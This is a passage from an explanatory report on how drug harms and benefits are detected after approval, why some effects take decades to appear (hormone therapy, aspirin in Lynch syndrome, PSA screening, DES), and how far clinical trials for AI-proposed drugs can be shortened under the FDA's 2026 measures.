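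Insurance claims alone might not have revealed the heart risk. Khosrow-Khavar and colleagues (2022) compared the same types of drug in about 100,000 American patients and found almost no difference in heart attacks and strokes overall (hazard ratio 1.01). When they restricted the analysis to patients who would have qualified for the trial, the ratio rose to 1.24, which was close to the trial's result, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

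Zasocitinib may well be safer than tofacitinib, because at normal doses it has little effect on JAK enzymes other than TYK2. The FDA approved deucravacitinib, another TYK2 inhibitor, without a boxed warning, although according to its label it is not known whether blocking TYK2 carries the risks seen with other JAK inhibitors. Selectivity cannot prevent harms that come from blocking TYK2 itself. People who inherit two copies of a variant that weakens TYK2 are more susceptible to tuberculosis, which suggests one possible harm.

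Testing the heart risk directly would take a large trial. If 5 in 1,000 patients a year have a heart attack or stroke without the drug, detecting a 50% increase takes about 15,600 patient-years in each group, or about 4,000 patients per group for four years. Many people with psoriasis are younger and healthier than the patients in the tofacitinib trial, so a trial in psoriasis might have to be even larger.

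### Surveillance of AI-designed drugs

A patient's body responds to a molecule in the same way whether a chemist or a computer designed it, so AI-designed drugs do not need a separate surveillance system. A drug's novelty is a better guide to how closely regulators should watch it. Zasocitinib is related to drugs whose harms are known, but a drug with a new target, like rentosertib, has no such precedent. Analysts would have to search thousands of possible diagnoses for unexpected harms, which produces many more false alarms than checking for known ones.

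The design method could matter in one respect, because developers use software to predict toxicity and discard molecules that score badly. If many companies rely on the same model and it overlooks a particular kind of liver damage, the same harm could appear in drugs that seem unrelated. Suppose 10,000 people take each of ten such drugs, and each drug causes one extra case per 10,000 patients. Each drug would have about one extra case, too few to notice, but together they would have about ten. Regulators could look for this pattern only if companies recorded which models they had used to select each molecule.

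AI treatment rules need different records. If software recommends too high a dose and the patient is harmed, a spontaneous report will probably name the drug. To trace the harm to the software, a hospital must record which version was in use, what it recommended and whether the doctor followed the advice. Otherwise an update that makes the rule worse could be mistaken for a change in the patients or the drug.

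### Why harm is easier to detect than benefit

Confounding is usually a smaller problem for unexpected harms than for benefits, because doctors cannot choose drugs based on a side effect nobody has heard of. Before 2024, for example, doctors had no reason to steer patients at risk of NAION away from semaglutide. Confounding can still occur, since diabetes both raises the risk of NAION and leads doctors to prescribe semaglutide, but comparing only people with diabetes removes much of it.

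Rare harms are also easier to detect than most benefits. If a condition almost never occurs without a drug, even a few cases among users can be convincing. When a drug prevents one heart attack in five, nobody can identify the patients whose heart attacks it prevented, and users might have fewer heart attacks because they were healthier to begin with. Spontaneous reports cannot show this benefit, since people do not report heart attacks that did not happen.

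Studies that follow patients without a comparison group cannot show how many would have improved without the drug. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies that Korean regulators had required, none of which had a comparison group. In the 22 that measured effectiveness, the results were broadly in line with the drugs' Phase 3 trials, but some of the patients might have improved anyway.

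Regulators can also reasonably act on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A mistaken warning about NAION does little harm, provided it does not frighten patients away from a treatment they need, whereas approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects with no benefit. The advantage of looking for harms rather than benefits is smaller when the suspected harm is a common disease, because a modest increase in heart attacks is as hard to separate from confounding as a modest decrease. Rofecoxib and tofacitinib both needed randomised trials for this reason.

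## Effects that take decades to appear

Some interventions need longer follow-up than rofecoxib or tofacitinib did. Healthy people take a preventive drug years before the disease would have appeared, and most of them would never have developed it. Screening may find a cancer that would not have killed the patient for another 15 years. A treatment that slowed ageing would have to delay illness and death from many causes. A drug taken during pregnancy or early childhood can harm the child in ways that appear only in adulthood. AI systems already propose such interventions, including the use of existing drugs to prevent Alzheimer's disease.

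Trials in healthy people take a long time partly because few participants fall ill in any given year. If a cancer affects one person in 1,000 each year, investigators need to follow 10,000 people for ten years, or 100,000 people for one year, to see 100 cases. The intervention itself may also take years to work, and a larger trial does not shorten that delay.

### Hormone therapy after the menopause

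Oestrogen relieves hot flushes, and doctors usually combine it with a second hormone, a progestin, to protect the lining of the womb. By the 1990s many also believed that oestrogen protected the heart. This belief rested on observational research such as the Nurses' Health Study, in which hormone users had less heart disease than other women. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992.

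The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to the hormone combination or a placebo. Its investigators stopped the trial in 2002, after about five years, because breast cancer was more common among women taking the hormones. Coronary heart disease was also more common in that group.

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, showed that differences in design could explain much of the conflict, which many observers had attributed to better health among the nurses who took hormones. In an early use of target trial emulation, they treated the nurses' records as a series of trials. In each, they compared women who had just started the combination with eligible women who had not.

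| Evidence on combined hormones and coronary heart disease | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Observational studies pooled in 1998 | 0.66 (0.53–0.84) |
| WHI trial, 2002 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Nurses reanalysed, first two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Nurses reanalysed, whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Nurses within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) |
| Other nurses | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) |

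The extra risk seems to come early, and the commentary *Point* explains that most hormone users in earlier observational studies were already past that period. Age may matter too. WHI participants were 63 on average, whereas women usually seek treatment for hot flushes between 45 and 55. The evidence on age is weaker, because a gap as large as the one between the last two rows would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result in advance, as analysts do in most emulations.

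In 2003 the FDA began adding warnings to hormone products, eventually including a boxed warning about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia. In November 2025 the agency asked companies to remove all three from the box, though the label still describes the cardiovascular and breast cancer risks elsewhere. FDA (2025) cites the age of the WHI participants and notes that the dementia studies enrolled only women aged 65 to 79. The agency also suspects that the box deterred women who would have benefited. Its figures imply that about 14 million American women in midlife have moderate or severe hot flushes, but only about 2 million received a prescription for systemic hormones in 2020.

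The new verdict may change too. The law firm Manatt points out in *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* that the FDA did not convene an advisory committee, and that none of the studies cited in support of the change was a large placebo-controlled trial. The evidence that hormones benefit the heart in younger women is still weaker than the evidence against starting them late to protect the heart. A woman who reached menopause at 51 in 2002 was 74 when the FDA changed the warning, too old for the new advice to help her.

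### Aspirin in Lynch syndrome

Lynch syndrome is an inherited fault in DNA repair that carries a lifetime bowel cancer risk of up to 74%. Between 1999 and 2005, investigators in the CAPP2 trial randomly assigned 861 people with the syndrome to 600 mg of aspirin a day or a placebo. Participants took the pills for about two years on average. The first result below comes from *Antiplatelet Agents for Cancer Prevention*, and the others come from *Cancer prevention with aspirin in hereditary colorectal cancer (Lynch syndrome)* (Burn, Sheth and colleagues, 2020).

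| Average follow-up | Outcome | Ratio, aspirin to placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | Bowel polyps or cancer | 1.00 (0.7–1.4) |
| 4.6 years | Bowel cancer | 0.63 (0.35–1.13) |
| 10 years | Bowel cancer | 0.65 (0.43–0.97) |

Each group had ten cases of bowel cancer in the first two years. After that there were 30 in the aspirin group and 48 in the placebo group. The estimated benefit barely changed between the second and third analyses, but the larger number of cancers made it more certain. Aspirin did not reduce other cancers linked to the syndrome, and 36 people in each group developed one.

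The investigators would have abandoned a treatment that works if they had judged aspirin by its effect on polyps, the obvious early measure for such a trial because most bowel cancers develop from them. Burn and colleagues suggest that aspirin may help to destroy abnormal cells long before they form a tumour, which would explain the delay, but nobody has confirmed this. The Women's Health Study showed a similar delay in women at ordinary risk. Low-dose aspirin had no effect on cancer after ten years, but bowel cancer was less common in the aspirin group by 18 years.

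Doctors still do not know the best dose of aspirin for people with Lynch syndrome. *Aspirin for cancer prevention in individuals with Lynch syndrome* (Burn, Borthwick and Gallon, 2026) reports on CaPP3, which compared three doses in 1,879 people. After a median of five and a half years, cancer rates were similar on 100 mg and 600 mg (hazard ratio 0.97, 0.67 to 1.42). Serious bleeding affected nobody on the lower dose and 11 people on the higher one. But the trial has no placebo group, and in the earlier CAPP2 trial the benefit took about five years to appear. The doses may look alike partly because none has had long to work. The last recruits will reach ten years of follow-up in 2029.

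### Prostate cancer screening

In 1993 investigators began a European trial of screening for prostate cancer with a blood test for PSA, a protein that the prostate makes. They randomly assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to receive either invitations for repeated tests or no invitation. The nine-year figures below come from the trial's 2009 report, and the later counts come from *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025).

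| Median follow-up | Reduction in prostate cancer deaths | Men invited per death prevented | Extra diagnoses per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 20% | 1,410 | 48 |
| 16 years | About 20% | 628 | 18 |
| 23 years | 13% | 456 | 12 |

The relative benefit of prostate cancer screening shrank after nine years, but the number of deaths prevented per 1,000 men invited tripled, from 0.7 to 2.2. Most men who die of prostate cancer do so many years after diagnosis, so few of the deaths that screening could prevent would have happened by nine years. The harms come sooner, because men have biopsies and surgery soon after a positive test. A health service that judged screening at nine years would have counted much of the harm but only a third of the deaths eventually prevented.

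The number of extra diagnoses also looked worse at first, falling from 34 per 1,000 men at nine years to 27 at 23 years as cancers in the uninvited group were diagnosed. Monique Roobol, who led the study, told Scheerders that at least half of those 27 cancers would probably never have caused symptoms (*Screening reduces prostate cancer mortality, even after more than twenty years*).

### Diethylstilbestrol

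From the early 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. Trials in the early 1950s found no benefit (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024, *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*), but doctors went on prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked DES to clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix, in young women whose mothers had taken it. The FDA issued a warning the same year.

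That study compared eight patients with 32 controls, as *Prenatal Dexamethasone for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* notes. Eight patients were enough because young women almost never develop this cancer otherwise. Hoover (2011) puts the risk in exposed daughters at 39 times the usual rate (15 to 104). More common harms were harder to establish. Exposed daughters had about 2.4 times the usual rate of infertility and, from the age of 40, 1.8 times the usual rate of breast cancer. Nobody could measure that increase in breast cancer until the daughters reached 40.

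The cancer risk may also persist into later life. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) studied women born between 1947 and 1971, when DES was in use. They found 186 cases at ages 45 to 49, compared with about 58 expected from the rates in earlier generations. The registries did not record whose mothers had taken the drug, so the team treated every woman born in those years as possibly exposed. Only a small fraction were exposed, so the excess among them could be much larger than these totals suggest, although the estimate is very uncertain.

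Researchers are now following the grandchildren. Titus and colleagues found no overall increase in cancer among exposed granddaughters (hazard ratio 0.83, 0.36 to 1.90). But most of these women were under 30 when they joined the study, and the team got contact details for only about half of those eligible.

The cancers came as a surprise because they took so long to appear, but doctors had reason to stop prescribing DES without knowing about them. By 1953 they had evidence that it did not prevent miscarriage. Acting on that evidence would have spared the children exposed over the next 18 years.

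### What happens to a trial over twenty years

Long follow-up reveals slow effects, but it also weakens the comparison between the groups, because some people assigned to the treatment stop taking it and some in the control group start. In CaPP3, 39% of participants stopped taking aspirin within two years. Suppose a drug halves the risk of a disease from 10% to 5%. If 40% of the treated group stop too early to benefit and 20% of the control group start taking the drug, the risks become 7% in the treated group and 9% in the control group. The trial then needs nearly seven times as many people to detect the difference.

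Changes in ordinary care have a similar effect. In an American trial of PSA screening, up to 90% of the control group had at least one PSA test, according to *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach to prostate cancer*. Such a trial largely compares screened men with other screened men, so finding no difference is weak evidence on whether the test saves lives.

Trials lose track of other participants. In CAPP2, 58 people in the aspirin group and 67 in the placebo group had no follow-up after the treatment period. The missing aspirin users would need to have had about 18 more bowel cancers than the missing placebo users to cancel the difference between the groups, which is unlikely. But an excess of only a few cases would make the result statistically non-significant. *Japanese society for cancer of the colon and rectum (JSCCR) guidelines 2024* weakly recommends against aspirin in Lynch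 syndrome and urges caution about CAPP2 because the number of evaluable participants fell by about 40% over 20 years.

Deaths from other causes also hide an effect. After 23 years, about half the men in the European prostate trial had died, whether or not they had been invited for screening. Screening lowered the share of men who died of prostate cancer by about 0.2 percentage points, and detecting a change that small in deaths from all causes would take about 800,000 men in each group. The trial therefore cannot support the conclusion in Sensible Medicine's *The PSA Screening Test and Humility* that detecting prostate cancer does not prolong life.

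An intervention may be out of date by the time its long-term results are known. Doctors now use MRI scans to decide who needs a biopsy, and they monitor many low-risk cancers instead of operating. Both changes should reduce the harms of screening, but Derek Rosario, a urologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, points out that no outcome data yet show that the newer methods prevent as many deaths. This is a greater problem for AI software, which developers may update every few months. A trial of screening software that starts in 2026 and reports deaths in 2046 would evaluate a program that hospitals had stopped using long before.

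### Which early measures deserve trust

As in shorter trials, the most trustworthy early measures are those that have predicted outcomes well across several treatments, such as LDL cholesterol for heart disease. Genetic studies can add evidence about lifelong exposure.

A necessary stage of a disease can also be a good measure. Regulators approved the first human papillomavirus vaccine in 2006 because it prevented precancerous changes in the cervix, which normally precede cervical cancer. Lei and colleagues (2020) later found 88% less cervical cancer among Swedish women vaccinated before the age of 17 than among unvaccinated women. The polyps in CAPP2 seemed to offer the same kind of evidence but did not predict the effect on cancer. A measure therefore needs both a plausible place in the disease process and a record of correct predictions, which ageing clocks lack.

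Two popular measures of screening are misleading. The first is survival after diagnosis. Suppose a man's cancer would cause symptoms at 70 and kill him at 74. If screening finds it at 65 and he still dies at 74, his survival after diagnosis rises from four years to nine. The second is the number of cancers found, which rises even if the extra cancers are harmless.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, are a better early measure because catching dangerous tumours earlier should reduce their number. The trial later recorded 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither the detection rate nor the interval cancer rate shows whether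 AI-supported reading will reduce deaths.

No early measure can cover a harm that nobody has thought of. A doctor examining a healthy newborn girl in 1950 had no reason to look for signs of a cancer that might appear when she was 20.

### What to record at the start

Since investigators cannot foresee every later question, they need to preserve the means of answering it.

| Record | What it makes possible |
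|---|---|
| The original random assignment, with consent to lifelong follow-up through health registers | A fair comparison after clinic visits end |
| Age, stage of disease and time since events such as the menopause | A test of whether the effect depends on when treatment starts |
| Doses and dates or, for software, the version, its inputs and its advice | Knowing which intervention the result concerns |
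| Treatment and tests received outside the trial, updated regularly | An estimate of how far the groups have converged |
| Pregnancies, with permission to contact the children later | Detection of harm in the next generation |
| Stored blood samples and original scans | Measurements that nobody has yet invented |

Registers make long follow-up much cheaper, but their quality varies. In CAPP2, register data matched the clinics' data almost perfectly for bowel cancer and less well for other cancers. Investigators can also lose access to data. Roobol says that changes in national privacy laws have made it impractical to combine the European prostate data again, so each country will continue alone. White and colleagues report that an American registry of DES-related cancers received fewer cases after a privacy law took effect in 2003, just as many of the daughters were reaching middle age. Investigators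 therefore need to get participants' permission for data sharing at enrolment, although a later law can still override it.

Researchers can partly address obsolescence by running new software on stored scans and checking whether it would have flagged the cancers that later killed people. This does not show whether earlier treatment would have saved those patients, so the new software still needs its own trial.

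Somebody also has to keep the records throughout follow-up, which may last 20 years. A start-up with one drug may not survive its first failed trial, so before the first participant enrols, its investigators should arrange for a university or public register to hold the data.

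## How far trials can be shortened

Some of the wait for a clinical answer is biological, such as the roughly five years aspirin took to affect bowel cancer in the CAPP2 trial. Much of the rest is spent on paperwork, recruitment and review, which developers and regulators can change.

### Where the time goes

| Part of the delay | Typical time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Months to more than two years before a first human trial | Clearer rules, a single ethics review, standard contracts, AI that drafts documents |
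| Recruitment | About 16 months | More hospitals, payment for patients' costs, AI that searches health records |
| Follow-up | Weeks for an infection, a year or more for many chronic diseases | A reliable early measure |
| Regulatory review | About 6 to 10 months | More reviewers, data that arrive in stages, AI that checks files |

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the delays in starting trials in its roadmap *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). On average, 380 days pass between a developer's request for an early meeting with the FDA and its application to begin human testing. The FDA then has 30 days to object, and ethics review and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months. In Australia, a trial can begin fewer than 70 days after the developer submits a final protocol. Companies use some of the 380 days to finish animal tests and learn how to make the drug, but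 HHS believes unclear rules lead many of them to produce data the FDA does not need at that stage.

AI can write a trial protocol quickly, but a hospital's lawyers still have to agree to the contract. The law firm Cooley, in *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), argues that the regulatory process causes part of the delay in American trials, so using AI within the existing rules cannot remove that part.

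AI may help more with recruitment. HHS cites a study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to take part. Software that reads health records could find many of the willing patients who are not in trials. But some of them live far from a trial hospital or cannot afford to take part, and busy doctors have little reason to refer them, all of which takes money to fix.

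Follow-up is the hardest part to shorten, because a trial cannot measure survival at five years in less than five years.

### How many events a trial needs

In a trial that compares how often something bad happens, such as a heart attack, the precision of the result depends mainly on the number of events. With two equal groups, the number needed is approximately

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln HR)²,

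where HR is the hazard ratio the trial should be able to detect and ln is the natural logarithm. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for false positives, and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. The table assumes that 2% of participants have an event each year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 2,800 | About 141,000 |
| 0.8 | About 630 | About 31,500 |
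| 0.5 | About 65 | About 3,300 |

Investigators could detect a hazard ratio of 0.8 by following 10,500 patients for three years or 31,500 for one. They could also enrol people at higher risk. If 8% of them had an event each year, about 7,900 patient-years would be enough, though the result might not apply to healthier people.

Enrolling more patients shortens the wait for events but not the time a treatment takes to work. Suppose a drug does nothing for two years and then cuts the rate of heart attacks by a fifth. The three-year trial of 10,500 patients would still record about 630 heart attacks, but two-thirds of them would occur before the drug began to work. The trial's chance of detecting the benefit would fall from 80% to about 14%.

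### Baricitinib for COVID-19

The fastest full cycle so far for an AI-proposed intervention took 27 months. In February 2020, Richardson and colleagues at BenevolentAI and Imperial College London proposed in The Lancet that baricitinib, an arthritis pill that blocks JAK enzymes, might treat the new coronavirus. They used BenevolentAI's software, which mapped published links between drugs, proteins and diseases, to look for drugs that block AAK1, a protein that helps viruses enter cells. Of 378 known AAK1 blockers, 47 were approved medicines, and six of those bound the protein strongly. The team favoured baricitinib because an ordinary dose should be enough to block AAK1, and because the drug might also calm the inflammation that damages patients' lungs.

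Three large randomised trials followed: ACTT-2 (Kalil et al., 2021), COV-BARRIER (Marconi et al., 2021) and RECOVERY, the largest (RECOVERY Collaborative Group, 2022).

| Trial | Patients | Died within 28 days, baricitinib | Died within 28 days, comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | 0.65 (0.39–1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8.1% | 13.1% | 0.57 (0.41–0.78) |
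| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% | 0.87 (0.77–0.99) |

ACTT-2 showed that patients given baricitinib recovered about a day sooner, but it recorded too few deaths to establish whether the drug saved lives. COV-BARRIER found a large reduction in deaths, but this needed confirmation because the trial had missed its main endpoint, which combined death with worsening illness. RECOVERY confirmed that the drug reduced deaths, though by less. The FDA authorised emergency use in November 2020 and gave full approval in May 2022. Counts of AI-discovered drugs leave baricitinib out because chemists had designed the molecule years earlier.

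The trials confirmed that baricitinib works but not the reasoning that led to it. Most of the benefit probably comes from calming the immune system, but the software's search started from a protein involved in viral entry. Other drugs that calm the immune system also reduced deaths from COVID-19, so doctors might well have tried baricitinib without the software.

Several conditions made this speed possible. Regulators had already approved baricitinib for arthritis, so doctors knew its dose and main side effects. Hospitals were full of eligible patients, and ACTT-2 enrolled all its participants in less than eight weeks. Patients recovered or died within weeks. RECOVERY recorded about 1,060 deaths in its baricitinib comparison, each within 28 days of the patient's enrolment. A trial in a disease with two events per 100 patients a year would need about 53,000 patient-years of follow-up to record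 as many events. ACTT and RECOVERY were also already running when their investigators added baricitinib, so much of the start-up work was done. Rentosertib, a new molecule for an uncommon disease that progresses over years, meets none of these conditions.

### Hydroxychloroquine in the same trial

RECOVERY also showed that a popular treatment, hydroxychloroquine, did not work. In early 2020 this malaria and arthritis drug looked at least as promising as baricitinib. Hydroxychloroquine and a closely related drug had slowed the virus in cultured monkey kidney cells, and a French team had reported good results in a small non-randomised study. The FDA authorised its emergency use in March.

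RECOVERY's investigators randomly assigned 1,561 patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the hydroxychloroquine group and 25.0% of the usual-care group had died (rate ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.23). The investigators stopped enrolling patients in this comparison in June, about ten weeks after it began, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug the same month. Other researchers then found that chloroquine, a closely related drug that had blocked the virus in monkey kidney cells, did not block it in human lung cells.

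### Designs that save patients or time

RECOVERY is a platform trial, which tests several drugs under one protocol and can add or drop drugs as it goes. The main saving comes from sharing a control group. Five separate trials with 300 patients per group need 3,000 patients, but a platform that compares all five drugs with one control group needs 1,800. The drawback is that if the control group does unusually badly by chance, all five drugs look better than they are.

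A platform trial's comparisons are fair only if the control patients joined at the same time as those on the drug, or if nothing that affects the outcome changed in between. In RECOVERY's hydroxychloroquine comparison, 25% of control patients died, but in its baricitinib comparison a year later, only 14% did. An analyst who compared patients given a drug in 2021 with controls from 2020 could have concluded that a drug with no effect prevented almost half of deaths.

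Platform trials can also speed up research on slow diseases, though they do not make the drugs more effective. The HEALEY trial in ALS tested each of its first four drugs for 24 weeks against a shared placebo group, and none met its primary endpoint.

Some platforms use adaptive allocation, which assigns more new patients to whichever treatment is doing best. This only helps if outcomes arrive early enough to guide later assignments. If a trial recruits steadily for 16 months and measures its outcome after 12, three-quarters of the patients will have joined before the first result arrives. The analysis must also account for changes over time. Suppose the death rate falls from 20% to 10% halfway through a trial of a useless drug. The first 200 patients are split equally between the drug and the control, but the drug looks better early on by chance, so 160 of the next 200 get it. Overall, 13.8%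 of patients on the drug die, compared with 17.1% of those on the control. Comparing patients within each period removes this false benefit.

Another approach is to embed a trial in routine care. In the RECOVERY trial, doctors filled in short forms, and national health records supplied much of the follow-up data. This made it practical for busy hospitals to take part, but the approach depends on routine records capturing the outcome accurately. These records are accurate for deaths but rarely contain a consistent score for itching or memory, so an embedded trial of an eczema cream or a dementia drug would need extra visits.

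A surrogate index is meant to shorten a trial's follow-up. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey et al., 2019), an economics paper, introduced the method. An analyst first uses older data to learn how a combination of early measures predicts the long-term outcome. The analyst then takes the same early measures in a new trial, predicts each participant's long-term outcome and compares the average prediction in the two groups. In a job-training programme in California, earnings and employment over the first year and a half gave a good estimate of the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

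The method assumes that the early measures together capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome, which is Prentice's condition applied to the whole set. It also assumes that the relation between the early measures and the outcome is the same in the new trial as in the older data.

Adding measures makes the first assumption more plausible but cannot guarantee it. Suppose that, for every 1,000 patients, a drug prevents 20 deaths by lowering cholesterol but causes 8 by raising blood pressure and 15 by disturbing hormones. Cholesterol alone predicts 20 fewer deaths. An index that includes blood pressure predicts 12 fewer, but there are actually 3 more because the index omits the hormonal effect.

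### The FDA's 2026 measures

In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report safety and efficacy signals to the agency as they arise. AstraZeneca is testing a treatment for lymphoma, and Amgen is testing one for lung cancer. The agency aims to remove the pauses between phases and eventually run "continuous" trials. Its chief AI officer at the time said this could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026).

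Faster reporting to the FDA could save time because the gaps between phases are long, but companies would still have to do the analysis and fundraising that they do during those gaps. Watching results continuously also creates more chances to act on chance results, unless the trial uses the stricter thresholds of a sequential test. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* notes that the agency will look only at measures agreed with the company in advance, which limits that risk. Companies and academics have asked the FDA to set specific goals and metrics for its related AI pilot, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

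The second set of measures came in June as part of Operation TrialBlazer. The FDA published clearer requirements for first trials in humans and estimates that companies can save 6 to 12 months by producing only the data they need. It also proposed a pilot in which universities and other research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the agency reviews each part as it is ready. Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* that the pilot formally began in September. HHS adds that the FDA may require a single ethics review for trials at several hospitals, because each hospital may now review the same protocol.

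The FDA's main argument is foreign competition. According to its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Phase 1 trials that can take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China. Officials argue that American patients lose access to experimental treatments when trials move abroad. HHS acknowledges that one of China's faster routes, trials led by individual researchers, involves some trade-offs in oversight and quality.

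Saving 6 to 12 months is worthwhile, but that is only 3% to 7% of a 15-year path from idea to approval. The June measures also include draft guidance on platform trials and similar designs, which could save more time. A group representing trial sites has questioned whether the guidance is practical for hospitals, according to RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA’s revised master protocols guidance*.

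Jensen (2026), in *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*, reports that HHS is considering the more radical step of ending the system of separate trial phases. Its new five-year programme, Surpass, will fund teams that try to turn clinical development into a "continuous learning system".

### One pivotal trial or two

The most disputed measure changes how much evidence the FDA requires. For decades it usually asked for two pivotal trials, the main trials on which it bases approval. In February 2026 two of its leaders announced that the default would become one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug works (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). They argue that this will bring drugs to patients sooner and cut costs, since a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million.

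They acknowledge the statistical case for two trials. If a drug does nothing, the chance of a falsely favourable result is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two. But they say this difference matters most when companies test substances with little biological promise, which they believe modern companies rarely do. They add that repeating a badly designed trial can reproduce its mistake.

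A second trial adds more when fewer of the tested drugs work. If 55% work, and each trial has 80% power, about 97.5% of drugs that pass one trial are effective. A second trial raises that to 99.9%, but requiring both to succeed rejects 36% of the effective drugs instead of 20%. If only 10% of the drugs work, 22% of those that pass one trial are ineffective, compared with less than 1% of those that pass two. A single trial is therefore easier to defend for a drug like zasocitinib, whose target other drugs had already validated, than for an AI-proposed drug with a new target. Two trials also provide more data on side effects.

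More than half of the drugs approved in 2020 relied on one pivotal trial, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, so the FDA's lower requirement is a smaller change than it sounds. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that approvals from 2017 onward were most often based on one study, and warns that this may weaken the evidence on safety and effectiveness.

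Critics objected to the process as well as the policy. Peter Pitts, a former FDA official quoted in Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026), asked who had been consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors Prasad and Makary listed were reasonable but said a short article could not cover all the details. Public Citizen, a consumer group, pointed out that Prasad and Makary cited no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they predicted.

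It is unclear how much of the policy survives. Makary has left the agency, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat by the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas. The FDA's June draft guidance is more cautious than the article and describes circumstances in which companies "may be able to rely on" one trial.

### How much could AI accelerate medicine?

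Some AI leaders expect a far larger change than regulators are planning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He accepts that experiments and trials take time, but argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or ambiguous effects, and that drugs with larger, clearer effects would need shorter trials.

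The event calculation supports part of this argument, since a drug that halves the rate of heart attacks needs about a tenth as many events as one that cuts it by a fifth. But a smaller trial reveals less about harm. A three-year trial with 65 events would need about 1,100 patients, half of them on the drug, and could easily miss a side effect that harms one patient in 200. Even a powerful drug can also take years to act.

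Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reached a more cautious view. They estimated the length of a research project as

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration + fixed time.

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months depend on biology and cannot be shortened. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes 19.5 months. If AI makes mental work 100 times faster and the other laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the three fixed months are 83% of that.

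The larger speed-ups come from individual tasks under favourable conditions, and most of the eight senior researchers surveyed for the paper thought these figures too high for designing and running experiments. Eight people are a small sample, and AI has improved greatly since the paper appeared in August 2025. But faster AI would not change the paper's main point, because it would not shorten the fixed part.

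The fixed part of a trial is usually much larger than in this example. Suppose a Phase 3 programme spends 8 months on start-up, 16 on recruitment, 12 on follow-up and 12 on analysis and review. If everything except follow-up became ten times faster, the total would fall from 48 months to about 16. If follow-up took five years instead, the total would fall only from 96 months to about 64.

The two sides are partly estimating different things. Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate how long one project takes, while Amodei predicts how much progress medicine makes in a decade. If ten times as many good drugs entered trials at once, and there were enough patients to test them all, progress could be much faster even if each drug still took years.

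### Competition for trial patients

Suppose 40,000 people have a disease, 5% of them join a trial, and each group needs 300 patients. The 2,000 volunteers are enough for three separate trials of one drug each, or for a platform that tests five drugs against a shared control group. If participation doubled, the platform could test 12 drugs. If AI systems proposed 100 plausible drugs, most would still have to wait.

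Ethics limits the supply further. Tomašev and colleagues point out that doctors may randomise patients only when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better. Each successful drug also raises the standard the next must beat, and a trial needs more patients to detect a smaller improvement.

Without coordination, competing proposals can divide patients among trials that are too small to produce reliable results. Bugin and Woodcock (2021), both then at the FDA, examined trials of COVID-19 treatments and found that only about 5% of the treatment groups were in trials that were both randomised and large enough. The RECOVERY trial avoided this problem partly because Britain's chief medical officers asked hospitals to prioritise a few national trials.

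Investment in AI drug discovery is not yet concentrated on the bottleneck in clinical trials. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, spending reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, but the consultancy McKinsey found that it goes mainly to areas such as molecule design. Better molecules would make some trials more likely to succeed, but more proposals of the same quality would only lengthen the queue for trials. Developers who cannot recruit more patients therefore need better proxies for choosing which drugs to test first.
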